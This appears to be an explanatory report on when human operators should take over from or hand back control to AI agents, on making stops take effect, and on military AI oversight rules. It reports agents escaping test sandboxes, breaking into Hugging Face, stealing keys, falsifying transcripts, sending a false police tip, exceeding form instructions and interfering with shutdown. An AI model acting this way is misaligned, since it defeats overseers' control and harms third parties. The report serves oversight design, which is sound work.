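The rate just after the second incident is 0.02 + 0.06 + 0.06 × e^(−5/10), or about 0.116. Handback comes about 16 minutes later if nothing else goes wrong. An operator wouldn't need to calculate any of this during a shift. With these numbers, after a long quiet period, the operator would take over if a second incident came within 11 minutes of the first.

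Each incident in the example leads directly to an average of 0.6 others (0.06 × 10), which lead to more. Without any checking, one incident therefore results in an average total of 2.5, including itself. This is the argument for stepping in early, provided the human can stop incidents from leading to others.

### Separate thresholds for takeover and handback

If the operator used 0.10 as the threshold for both decisions, they would hand back control less than two minutes after taking over. The rate would still be five times the baseline, and any new incident would force another takeover. With the lower threshold for handback, the operator keeps control for at least 14 minutes.

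The lower threshold also determines how many mistakes the AI can make once it is back in control. If the operator hands back control at a rate of 0.04, one new mistake brings the rate back to 0.10 and the operator has to take over again. If the operator waited until the rate fell to 0.03, which would take about 23 minutes, the AI could make one mistake without the operator having to take over.

Engineers call a gap like this hysteresis. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that hysteresis guarantees a minimum time between switches if the score changes smoothly. But an incident rate jumps, so here the guarantee covers only the time from takeover to handback. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) describes another rule, which allows handback only after the risk has stayed acceptable for a set number of seconds.

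Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, tested software without such a gap. It compared a robot's speed towards its goal with the speed an ideal planner would have reached. When the shortfall passed a single threshold, the software switched control from whichever was driving, the operator or the robot, to the other. In a small pilot experiment it switched so often that the researchers called it "intrusive and impractical". Their next version left control alone if the robot was reversing, because the driver was probably backing out of trouble. A command system would need a similar exception so that it didn't interrupt someone correcting a mistake.

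The operator should compare the handback threshold with the rate the AI would have if it were working alone. In the simulations that Yan and colleagues ran, checking immediately reduces the part of the rate that comes from past incidents. If an operator in the example took over and checked with 80% effort, the rate would fall at once from 0.116 to 0.039, which is below the handback threshold only because someone is checking.

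### What each switch costs

Yan and colleagues' policy does not use fixed thresholds. It sets a switching rate, which determines how likely a switch is in each short interval. For an ideal supervisor who knows everything about the simulated project, they derive

switching rate = (value of the other mode − value of the current mode − 0.20) ÷ 0.30

The rate must stay between 0 and 4. The 0.20 is the penalty for a switch, and the 0.30 comes from a separate penalty on high switching rates. A takeover happens only if human control is worth at least 0.20 more than AI control, and a handback only if AI control is worth at least 0.20 more than human control. The switch penalty therefore creates a gap of its own between the two thresholds.

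Beyond that point, a switch becomes more likely as the advantage grows. With an advantage of 0.35, the switching rate is 0.5, which gives a 39% chance of a switch within one unit of the model's time. With an advantage of 0.80, the chance is 86%. Yan and colleagues say this represents sustained supervision and is "not a guaranteed instantaneous emergency stop". A command post could hardly leave a takeover to chance, so it would need to convert such a policy into definite thresholds.

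*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) also derives different conditions for takeover and handback from the cost of switching, and it allows for an operator who may not step in. In its simulation, an attempt to take over costs 0.3, whether or not it succeeds. If the chance of success is 70%, the human's advantage has to exceed 0.43 (0.3 ÷ 0.7) to justify the attempt. At 30%, it has to exceed 1.0. The machine can make the transfer certain by requesting it, which adds 0.2 to the cost, so a request is worthwhile once the human's advantage exceeds 0.5. If the chance that the operator will step in unprompted is below 60%, a request is justified at a smaller advantage than an unprompted attempt. This gives some mathematical support to takeover requests, especially for operators like the ones in Kyoto who never interrupted.

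They tested the policy on a simulated drone that had to descend to a set height. Their optimal policy had a cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 for a human in control throughout and 45.6 for the software alone. A rule that used one threshold for the drone's error had a cost of 55.3, higher than never switching. This rule switched only 0.92 times per flight on average, about half as often as the optimal policy, so rapid switching doesn't seem to be the cause here. It seems to have switched at the wrong moments, likely in part because it waited for a large error, when switching has a higher cost in their model. The paper's conclusion reports cost reductions of 35% and 47% relative to the human and the software, but the figures in its table give 6% and 11%.

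### Whether past errors predict the next one

A policy that takes past incidents into account is useful only if incidents cluster. Yan and colleagues looked for clustering in two sets of records. The first was *AgentLogs* (2026), which contains 635,886 coding-agent sessions on public GitHub projects, nearly all by GitHub's Copilot agent. They used 163 sessions from five projects, fitting their models to 85 and testing them on the other 78, which contained 52 incidents. The second was a set of 950 runs from *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), which puts 12 models under pressure to meet a performance target.

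In both cases, they compared a model that used data on earlier incidents with one that had the same background information but no incident history. The score, measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms), rewards a model for predicting incidents when they happen and penalises it for predicting them when they don't.

| Prediction | Gain from knowing the history | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
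| When an incident happens in a coding session | 10.0 nats | 3.0 to 17.6 |
| When it happens and which type it is | 15.3 nats | 6.1 to 25.2 |
| Whether a decision in a benchmark run fails | 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions | 1.9 to 7.0 |

Using the history improves the model's timing predictions by an average of 0.19 nats per incident, roughly equivalent to rating each incident 21% more likely just before it happened. The improvement is real but too small for a supervisor to predict when the next error will come.

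The coding result also rests on very few sessions. Of the 78 test sessions, 49 had no incidents and 21 had one, so all 23 follow-up errors came from the other eight. The sessions with one incident could only test whether the model predicted follow-up errors that did not occur. An earlier test on 26 sessions had given smaller gains, with 95% intervals that included zero. Yan and colleagues then moved more sessions into the test set, and they call the analysis exploratory. The incident labels are also provisional.

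Errors can also cluster without one leading to the next. The 163 sessions total about 1.4 million minutes, or an average of six days each, including idle time, but sessions in the latest round of review averaged about 45 recorded actions. An agent can make mistakes only while it is working, so bursts of work would produce bursts of errors. The model without history accounted for a session's age, which corrects for only part of this effect.

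The benchmark runs avoid that problem because Yan and colleagues counted decisions instead of minutes. But most of the 270 failures they counted were mundane errors, such as calling a tool without saying what it should do, rather than the rule violations the benchmark was designed to provoke. The result shows that an agent that has just botched a command is somewhat more likely to botch another, but not whether breaking one rule makes it more likely to break a second.

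The cause of the clustering affects what an operator should do. If errors cluster because part of the task is hard, the human takes over the hard part, and 16 quiet minutes won't make it easier for the AI. If they cluster because the agent's notes still contain false information, someone has to correct it. A handback should therefore require more than a low incident rate. In the fuel example, the officer would check that the assistant had this morning's stock figures before handing back control.

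### Results in simulation

Yan and colleagues tested their policy in a simulated project they built, not on real agents or supervisors. In the simulation, incidents cluster, checking reduces the clustering, and the AI's recommendations get worse after an action incident. They trained the policy by trial and error (reinforcement learning), with a fading record of past incidents as one of its inputs. Scores are in arbitrary units, and higher (less negative) is better.

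| Policy | Starting with the AI in control | Starting with the human in control |
|---|---|---|
| AI throughout | −98.1 | – |
| Human throughout | – | −96.0 |
| Learned switching, without the fading record | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Learned switching, with the fading record | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Approximate best possible, with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |

The policy with the record did better than always leaving the AI in control or always keeping a human in control. It closed about 93% of the gap between the AI-only arrangement and the approximate best, and about 75% of the smaller gap between the human-only arrangement and the same approximate best. Without the record, the policy that started with a human did worse than a human who never handed over. On these numbers, an organisation that can't track incidents properly might do better to keep a person in charge.

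However, adding the record lowered the scores of two of the three other learning methods the researchers tried, and raised those of the third only slightly. The published intervals also leave out the variation from training the same policy again.

Yan and colleagues then changed the simulated conditions and trained new policies. In runs that started with the AI in control, the human's share of the time rose from 0.9% to 46% and then 74% as they increased the strength of clustering from half its normal level to one and a half times that level. Incidents fell slightly, from 5.6 to 5.1 per run, because the policy supervised the riskier AI much more closely. A low incident count may therefore reflect the supervision more than the AI's safety, and cutting supervision because of it would be a mistake.

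The fixed cost of human work also had a large effect. When it rose from 75% to 125% of its normal level, the human's share of the time fell from 76% to 14%, and incidents rose from 5.1 to 6.2 per run. The policy traded more incidents for less human work because its designers had put human work and the damage from errors on a single scale. That may be acceptable for software projects, but in a command system the same policy would allow more wrong orders during a staff shortage, unless someone set a fixed limit on errors.

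### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the supervisor learns of each incident as it happens. If the operator in the example hears about the second incident 10 minutes late and nothing else has gone wrong, the rate has fallen to 0.055 and the rule no longer triggers a takeover, even though the AI has just spent its most dangerous 10 minutes unsupervised. On average, an AI in that position would make about one more mistake in that time. Yan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that delays may make sustained supervision more valuable. Their labels came from reviewers who could use evidence from later in the session, which no operator would have had.

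Missing an incident is worse than detecting it late. If a monitor overlooks a false belief, the calculated incident rate keeps falling and the operator hands control back to an AI that is still wrong. Any rule based on incident counts is therefore only as reliable as the monitors or people that detect the incidents.

The human in the model is reliable and fully competent from the moment of takeover. Real operators, like the drivers in the takeover experiments, need time to work out what is going on. An operator who needed five minutes would spend almost a third of the 16-minute takeover catching up. The model could account for this delay with a higher switching fee, which would widen the gap between takeover and handback. The fee should probably also rise with the time since the operator last did the work, but Yan and colleagues keep it constant.

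The assumption that checking reduces later errors has the least support. In the simulation, full effort removes the effect of past incidents, leaving only the baseline. Yan and colleagues cite experiments in which feedback, including feedback from people, helped language models to repair code, though the results depended on the quality of the feedback. Neither of their own datasets shows what happens to an agent's error rate after a person steps in. In the example, the chance of getting through the 16 minutes to handback without another incident is 73% if checking stops all the follow-up errors and 34% if it stops none. An organisation could measure the effect of checking by randomly assigning human checks after some incidents in an exercise, then comparing the error rates that followed checked and unchecked incidents.

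Coding is also a poor stand-in for command because a programmer can usually undo a bad edit, and so can reasonably wait for a second mistake before taking over. In the model, an error's severity does not depend on what came before, and there is no special rule for irreversible errors. The model suits long tasks with many small, recoverable mistakes, such as planning supply routes over a week. Commanders in Iraq did something similar on a longer timescale when they put the Patriot launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado. But counting earlier incidents could not have saved the Tornado's crew, who were killed by a single misidentification. Yan and colleagues accept that critical incidents may need an immediate override, but their model does not cover this.

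## Making a stop take effect: AI agent incidents of 2026

In Yan and colleagues' model, the AI stops acting as soon as a person takes over. But real agents start other agents, leave jobs in queues and hold credentials that may keep working after someone switches the agents off. In two incidents in July 2026, staff ended the runs and then had to track down what the agents had left behind.

### One order and where it goes

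The Eurasia Review opinion article *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical logistics system whose main screen shows that a stop was received while a delegated agent keeps changing shipments through a separate service.

At 09:00, an AI command system decides to send 20 trucks of medical supplies over a bridge. It books six trucks from a civilian haulier, schedules eight army trucks to leave at 09:30, and starts a second agent to find drivers for the other six. At 09:10, an engineer calls to say that the bridge is unsafe, and the operator presses stop. The screen immediately shows "Stopped", and the main program will make no more decisions, but all 20 trucks may still go.

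The stop never reached the second agent, which is a separate process with its own instructions. The scheduler will send the 09:30 departure order whether or not the program that created it is still running. The second agent also has an access token, a digital pass that expires at 10:00. Many servers check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they would accept this one for another 50 minutes. The haulier's booking is on another company's computers, and only the haulier can cancel it.

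| What carries on | What the operator has to withdraw | Independent record that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| The second agent | The process, and any program that would restart it | The host machine's list of running processes |
| The 09:30 departure | The job in the scheduler | The scheduler's queue, then the trucks' position trackers |
| The access token | The token, and the key that signs tokens if an agent could have copied it | The dispatch server's refusal of a test order that uses the old token |
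| The haulier's booking | The booking itself | The haulier's cancellation notice |

Each record comes from a system that carries out or permits the action, not from the AI's own statement that it has stopped.

The operator should deal with these in order of deadline. If the haulier's trucks leave at 09:20, the operator should phone the haulier before dealing with the scheduler. Designers could shorten the list by sending every order for army trucks through one dispatch server, which the operator could block with a single command. The operator's own credentials have to keep working after that command, because an operator locked out of the map and the radio can't take over.

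### Confirming a stop

A log with no new entries is weak evidence that an agent has stopped. Suppose the second agent changes an order once every five minutes on average, at random times. If it is still running, the chance of seeing no change for two minutes is e^(−2/5), or 67%. The chance of seeing no change falls to 5% only after 15 minutes, which in this example is 09:25, after the haulier's trucks have left.

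A test order shows within seconds whether the old token still works. The operator's software could use that token to request a move by a truck that doesn't exist. If the dispatch server refuses because the token is invalid, the token no longer works there. If the server accepts the token, the operator knows that the stop has failed, and no truck moves. The test covers only one token on one server, so each path needs its own test.

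Sometimes the operator gets no answer. An article in Eurasia Review distinguishes evidence that a system exceeded its authority, evidence that people failed to contain it in time, and missing evidence, which leaves control unverified. The article argues that organisations should reduce the system's permissions when evidence is missing, because they tend to carry on when they can't prove that anything is wrong. If the haulier doesn't pick up the phone, the operator should assume that six trucks are on their way and send someone to the bridge.

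### The AISI test runs

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. AISI stopped its agents quickly once it knew about the problem.

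| When | Detection and stopping |
|---|---|
| 25 July | The unsanctioned actions begin |
| Morning of 28 July | Security monitoring flags data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from |
| Minutes later | The evaluation team starts reviewing the agent's activity, and soon finds malicious code that it had submitted to a public software project |
| Within an hour of the alert | Staff end all the runs, isolate the relevant machines and disable internal access to the most capable models |
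| Following hours and days | Staff review the full set of runs |

Detection took about three days and stopping took at most an hour, so a faster stop button would have made almost no difference. The alert came from general network monitoring, not from monitoring of the evaluation itself. It also depended on the agent using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, so an agent using an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run.

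Ending a run didn't undo what the agent had already set up. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what was left and notify the users the agent had contacted. A human maintainer had refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of some of it had opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases human vigilance had prevented it, with no technical barrier as a backup.

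### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop its agents. In July 2026, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got out through Artifactory, a server OpenAI ran to supply them with software packages, which they also used as a message board. The table is based on the technical report OpenAI published in August, with times in UTC.

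| Date | What OpenAI learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | No stop reported |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After a server outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator access | Took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials; tests resumed on 7 July |
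| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert flagged unusual account activity | Investigated, and began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Evidence linked its agents to the break-in | Blocked the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 message-board repositories |
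| 23 July | Staff reported that all work with the model family had shut down | Locked down the models' weights |
| 29 July | Staff found another version from the same family | Shut it down |

On 27 June the monitoring worked and the responders correctly identified the source, but nobody ordered a stop. Two weeks later the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. OpenAI is now defining which behaviours require escalation and who may pause or end the activity, rules that would have helped the on-call staff more than another alarm.

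The stop on 5 July closed the routes OpenAI knew about. Responders rebuilt the server, removed a credential the agents shared and blocked the vulnerable paths. But revoking the credentials had not disconnected the agents from the server. Less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents had reached the internet again, and they later exploited another unknown flaw in the same software.

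On 19 July, responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, an agent had created a new administrator account. Such an account can remain after the agent that created it is stopped, and responders did not delete this one until 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after the first stops.

A stolen signing key caused a more serious problem. On 13 July, agents stole the key the server used to sign its access tokens. On 19 July, agents running a different model found the stolen material in the server's storage and used it to make themselves a new administrator token. Cancelling individual tokens doesn't stop someone who can make more, so responders also have to replace the key.

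The version found on 29 July shows how hard it is to confirm a stop across a large organisation. The report that everything had shut down was wrong for six days. OpenAI describes this version as low-traffic, so a search for unusual activity could easily have missed it. A list of every machine running the model, taken from the computing cluster, would have been better evidence than the teams' reports.

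OpenAI's account of its response has no outside confirmation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI, but they studied the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, not OpenAI's response. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Activity wound down after many of the runs ended early on 12 July, a week before OpenAI began stopping runs. METR doesn't know why they ended. An operator who had pressed stop that morning would have seen activity fall and might have wrongly concluded that the stop had worked.

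METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it look as though they had run a different command than they really had. The falsifications METR saw were small, and the percentage is rough because METR relied heavily on AI agents to read over a thousand very long transcripts. Even so, operators shouldn't use a transcript that an agent can alter to confirm that a stop worked.

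### Anthropic's false police tip

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions by its Claude models, some of which had gone unnoticed for weeks. In one, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running in an automated test when it sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, Anthropic told the police that it had stopped the test process after discovering the incident. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Stopping the test could not recall the tip, though ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that the police system treated it as spam and no investigator saw it.

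ITmedia describes another case in which the same model had instructions to fill in a form without submitting it. It submitted the form because it wrongly predicted that another confirmation screen would follow. Software could prevent this by holding every submission until a person or a separate program releases it.

ITmedia also reports that Anthropic decided to cut internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring worked. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, describes a narrower restriction on some types of access during testing in the training process. Cutting a network connection is crude, but it is easier to confirm than whether every agent has stopped, because network equipment keeps its own record of traffic. It suits a test, where a pause harms nobody, but cutting a supply system's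 network leaves drivers on the road without orders.

An agent may also stop itself. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that in one of three break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July, an unreleased model ended its attack when it realised the target was a real organisation. Anthropic saw this as encouraging, but an operator can't rely on it, since the other two incidents did not end that way.

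### Interventions short of a shutdown

An operator whose only option is to shut everything down may accept a doubtful order to avoid the disruption. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) proposes a range of temporary interventions, after which the automation resumes. He distinguishes these from an emergency stop, which ends the process and may require an awkward restart, and from reconfiguration, which changes the system permanently. He orders his six levels from least to most mental effort. The supply examples below are invented.

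| Level | Intervention | Supply example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause the process or reject a decision | Hold a convoy until a storm passes |
| 2 | Take over detailed control or change one decision | Route this convoy by hand |
| 3 | Temporarily change data, a threshold or a rule | Mark a bridge as closed for today |
| 4 | Make a temporary change to explore its effects | Require a larger fuel reserve on one trip and see which route the system picks |
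| 5 | Set a temporary change for a future period or type of case | Ban night convoys next week |
| 6 | Change several linked processes, allowing for side effects | Delay the food and fuel convoys so that they don't meet at the same bridge |

Herrmann suggests reconfiguring the system when operators keep making the same intervention. For example, if an operator marks the same bridge as closed every morning, someone should correct the map. Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, and he has not tested them.

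Herrmann supports temporary interventions with the example of lorry drivers who switch off an automatic brake assistant to avoid needless braking near motorway entrances, then sometimes forget to switch it back on. A button that paused the assistant for a set time would solve this. The monitor that OpenAI added to its long-running model also works at the first level, by pausing a session until the user decides whether to continue.

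But automatic resumption is dangerous when the operator suspects a fault. If the operator pauses the routing system for 10 minutes to check a bridge and the check takes 12, the system starts sending trucks again on the same wrong data. A timer can end a pause for a storm, but a pause for a suspected error should last until a person confirms the fix. Herrmann's design also keeps the automation active in the background, ready to resume, which is reasonable for a brake assistant but not for an agent that may still have administrator access.

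### Agents that learn from being interrupted

An agent that learns by trial and error may learn from its interruptions and start to avoid them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn a larger reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to stop the robot and bring it in. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, it may learn to stay indoors.

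Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's actions and keep it out of what the agent learns about the task. Whether this works depends on the learning method. Two common methods estimate the value of an action differently:

Q-learning: reward now + value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward now + value of the next action actually taken

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 for bringing in a box from outside, 6 for sorting, and 0 for turning back empty-handed. Q-learning values going out at 10 however often someone forces the robot back, because it counts only the best next action once outside, which is to carry a box. Sarsa averages what happened, so it values going out at 5 if half the trips end in an interruption. That is less than the 6 for sorting, so the Sarsa robot learns to stay inside.

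Orseau and Armstrong proved that, under certain conditions, a Q-learning agent's behaviour converges on what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it, so it learns neither to avoid nor to seek interruptions. Sarsa, another learning algorithm, has this property only when modified. They also extended the idea to an idealised agent that can learn in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run the agent itself.

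The guarantee applies only to what the agent learns in the long run, so it doesn't cover an agent that is still learning. The scheme also has to ignore some interruptions so that the agent can explore enough, though the share it ignores shrinks towards zero over time. An operator trying to stop a convoy could hardly accept that. The proof doesn't show that a stop will reach a second agent or cancel a queued job, or rule out an agent disabling the stop button for an unrelated reason.

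It is also of limited help with language models, which developers usually train with other methods. A language-model agent that has never been shut down can still read about a shutdown in its instructions and work out that it would be unable to finish its task. In tests, some language models have sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. How often this happens varies widely with the model and the wording of the instructions.

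### Protecting the stop channel

If one command can stop every agent, an enemy could forge it to disarm a force or block it to keep a faulty system running. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) warns that as machines replace soldiers who could question an order, a hacker, a coup plotter or a misaligned AI may be able to seize control of a military through a single point. He describes three kinds of safeguards from nuclear command, which can also protect the channel that carries a stop command.

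Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders, which requires cryptographic authentication and hardened systems. A stop would need a signature that no agent could produce, and a serial number so that nobody could replay an earlier handback. The agents that METR studied sent each other messages such as HOLD and STOP on a board that any of them could write to. If an operator's stop had arrived the same way, the agents could not have told it from another agent's message. On 19 July, agents read credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI's timeline records no use of them, but the keys for monitoring and stopping agents should be kept where the agents can't reach them.

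Containment limits how much of the force one compromised part can control. A supply system could have ten regions with separate keys, so that a thief with one key could stop or restart only a tenth of the trucks. But stopping every truck then takes ten commands, and the operator has to confirm each region separately. If each command has an independent 99% chance of getting through, all ten succeed only about 90% of the time.

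Soundness of command checks the people at the top. It either requires more than one of them to approve an order or lets those further down refuse it on narrow grounds such as legality. Torges expects commanders to welcome the first two safeguards, because they protect the commanders' own control, and to resist this one because it constrains them.

Requiring two officers to approve a stop could make it too slow, or prevent it altogether if either is out of reach. For a supply convoy, one person should therefore be able to stop the system, and two should have to agree before it restarts. Air defence is harder, because one deceived or disloyal officer could leave a base open to attack. A commander might let one officer hold fire on a single target but require two to switch off the battery.

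Nuclear procedures are also designed for orders that almost never come, whereas an operator might have to stop a supply agent several times a week. If authentication takes a minute, it cuts into the operator's other work, and people will look for ways around it.

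## What the rules require, and the case for setting limits in advance

The UN regulation on automated cars gives a driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car normally begins to stop. Rules for military AI contain nothing so exact. They mostly require that people can exercise judgement or intervene, and leave armed forces to decide how quickly and on what evidence. Some military researchers think these rules focus on the wrong moment. They argue that a person who can only step in at the end has little control, so commanders should build their intentions and limits into the software before a mission starts.

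### Four texts compared

Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a set of voluntary commitments that the United States launched in 2023. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" civilian systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, and its parties are working in Geneva on rules for lethal autonomous weapons.

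| | Directive 3000.09 | Political Declaration | AI Act, Article 14 | UN draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | Be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways | Let overseers override the system or halt it in a safe state | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", the experts' current term |
| Whom it binds | The US Department of Defense | Nobody legally | Companies that supply high-risk systems in the EU | Nobody yet |
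| Time limit | No number, but supervised weapons must allow a stop before unacceptable damage | None | None | None reported |
| Test | Realistic trials, repeated after changes | "Appropriate and rigorous" testing | No set test of the stop | Negotiators deleted "predictably" and "reliably" |
| Information for the operator | System status and clear controls | Training on the system's limits | The system's limits and signs of faults | Negotiators deleted a human check of targets that AI selects |

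### The Pentagon's directive

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* comes closest to setting a time limit in its definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which selects and attacks targets itself while a person watches. The operator must be able to end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. This implies a time limit, but the Directive doesn't specify how many seconds operators have or what share of them must be able to act in that time. The Patriot crews of 2003 also had the power to veto an attack, but it didn't save anyone.

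The Directive requires more of designers. They must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and make its controls understandable to a trained operator. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or request the operator's input before continuing.

Writers disagree about whether the Directive requires a person to approve each strike. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, noted that the department's policy never used the phrase "human in the loop". Most new autonomous weapons had to pass a review by senior officials, but cyber weapons were exempt. An opinion article, Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, reads the Directive as requiring human involvement whenever AI uses lethal force, but does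 not explain how. The wording fits the CSIS reading better, because a commander can exercise judgement by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then chooses its own targets.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that in 2016 US diplomats described the phrase "appropriate levels" as deliberately vague, because the right amount of judgement depends on the setting. The vagueness is reasonable in a policy that covers both a ship's missile defences and a drone hunting tanks, but it gives testers nothing to measure.

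The 2023 revision changed little of this. Breaking Defense reported that the revision expanded the policy from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart and a working group to guide officials, but imposed no major new limits. A larger change may come from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which on 5 June 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The press has not reported the announcement of a new version, though one may exist.

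The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. This includes finding out what the system has done as well as stopping it. But the definition sets no deadline for the correction, so one made after a missile lands would arguably satisfy it.

The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on. This makes military sense, because a supplier that objected or was hacked could otherwise shut down a weapon in battle. Pentagon officials and Anthropic had clashed in February over using Claude in fully autonomous weapons. But the rule also removes a safeguard, because a developer that discovered a dangerous fault could warn the military but couldn't switch the model off. Stopping it would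 depend on the military's own operators.

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the new version should cover command software as well as drones and missiles. They argue that software which picks the targets and directs the weapons makes the decision that matters, so it should count as an autonomous weapon itself. Their proposed definition covers software that can select and attack targets without further human intervention, which would leave out Maven as the Pentagon describes it, because a person approves each strike. But they also write that the Directive should cover any software whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include Maven. Under the narrower wording, a single click of approval could keep a targeting system outside the Directive's tests.

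A U.S. Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but its approval does not make them law (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, July 2026).

### Voluntary promises and a civilian law

Under the Political Declaration, states should build safeguards into military AI, such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. They should also give each system a well-defined use, test it for that use and train people to recognise automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

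Article 14 requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a decision and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Designers therefore have to plan the fallback state as well as the stop.

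For one use, identifying people remotely (for example, by matching a face on a camera), the article also requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for some police and border work. The article does not require the supplier to show that a typical overseer can notice a fault and stop the system in time.

The AI Act excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, so it gives no protection to an officer supervising targeting software. If a company sells the same routing program to an army and a hospital, the exclusion doesn't cover the hospital's use. Civilian overseers still have to wait for the Act's protection. The first high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but an amending law delayed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety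 laws cover, such as lifts.

### What negotiators removed in Geneva

The UN talks came closest to an international rule on checking targets. In September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). On the last day, American and Russian delegates got several safeguards removed. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing The Washington Post, reports that these safeguards included requirements that systems operate "predictably" and "reliably", and that a person verify a military target identified by AI before a strike.

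Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, which relays the same story, adds that the changes took about 15 hours in a closed session. Each of the two delegations had about ten lawyers, twice as many as other countries had, and smaller delegations could not keep up. This account comes from three unnamed people through one newspaper.

The deletion doesn't make unverified strikes legal, because humanitarian law already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. The deleted sentence would have made clear that a person must check the target. Without it, a government could argue that a second program had checked the target, even if both programs relied on the same faulty image.

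In November, the treaty's members met to decide what to do with the text. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that they gave the experts two more years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and some delegations refused to accept "negotiate" in the mandate, so the members settled on "develop".

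### China's position and nuclear weapons

China has called for a ban on some autonomous weapons since 2018, but it describes them very narrowly. The weapons must be lethal, impossible for anyone to control at any point in a mission or switch off once they start, indiscriminate in whom they kill, and able to learn to exceed what people expect of them. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, call these criteria technologically and logically implausible. If a weapon has to meet all of them, adding a stop button would take it outside the ban, even if no operator could press the button in time.

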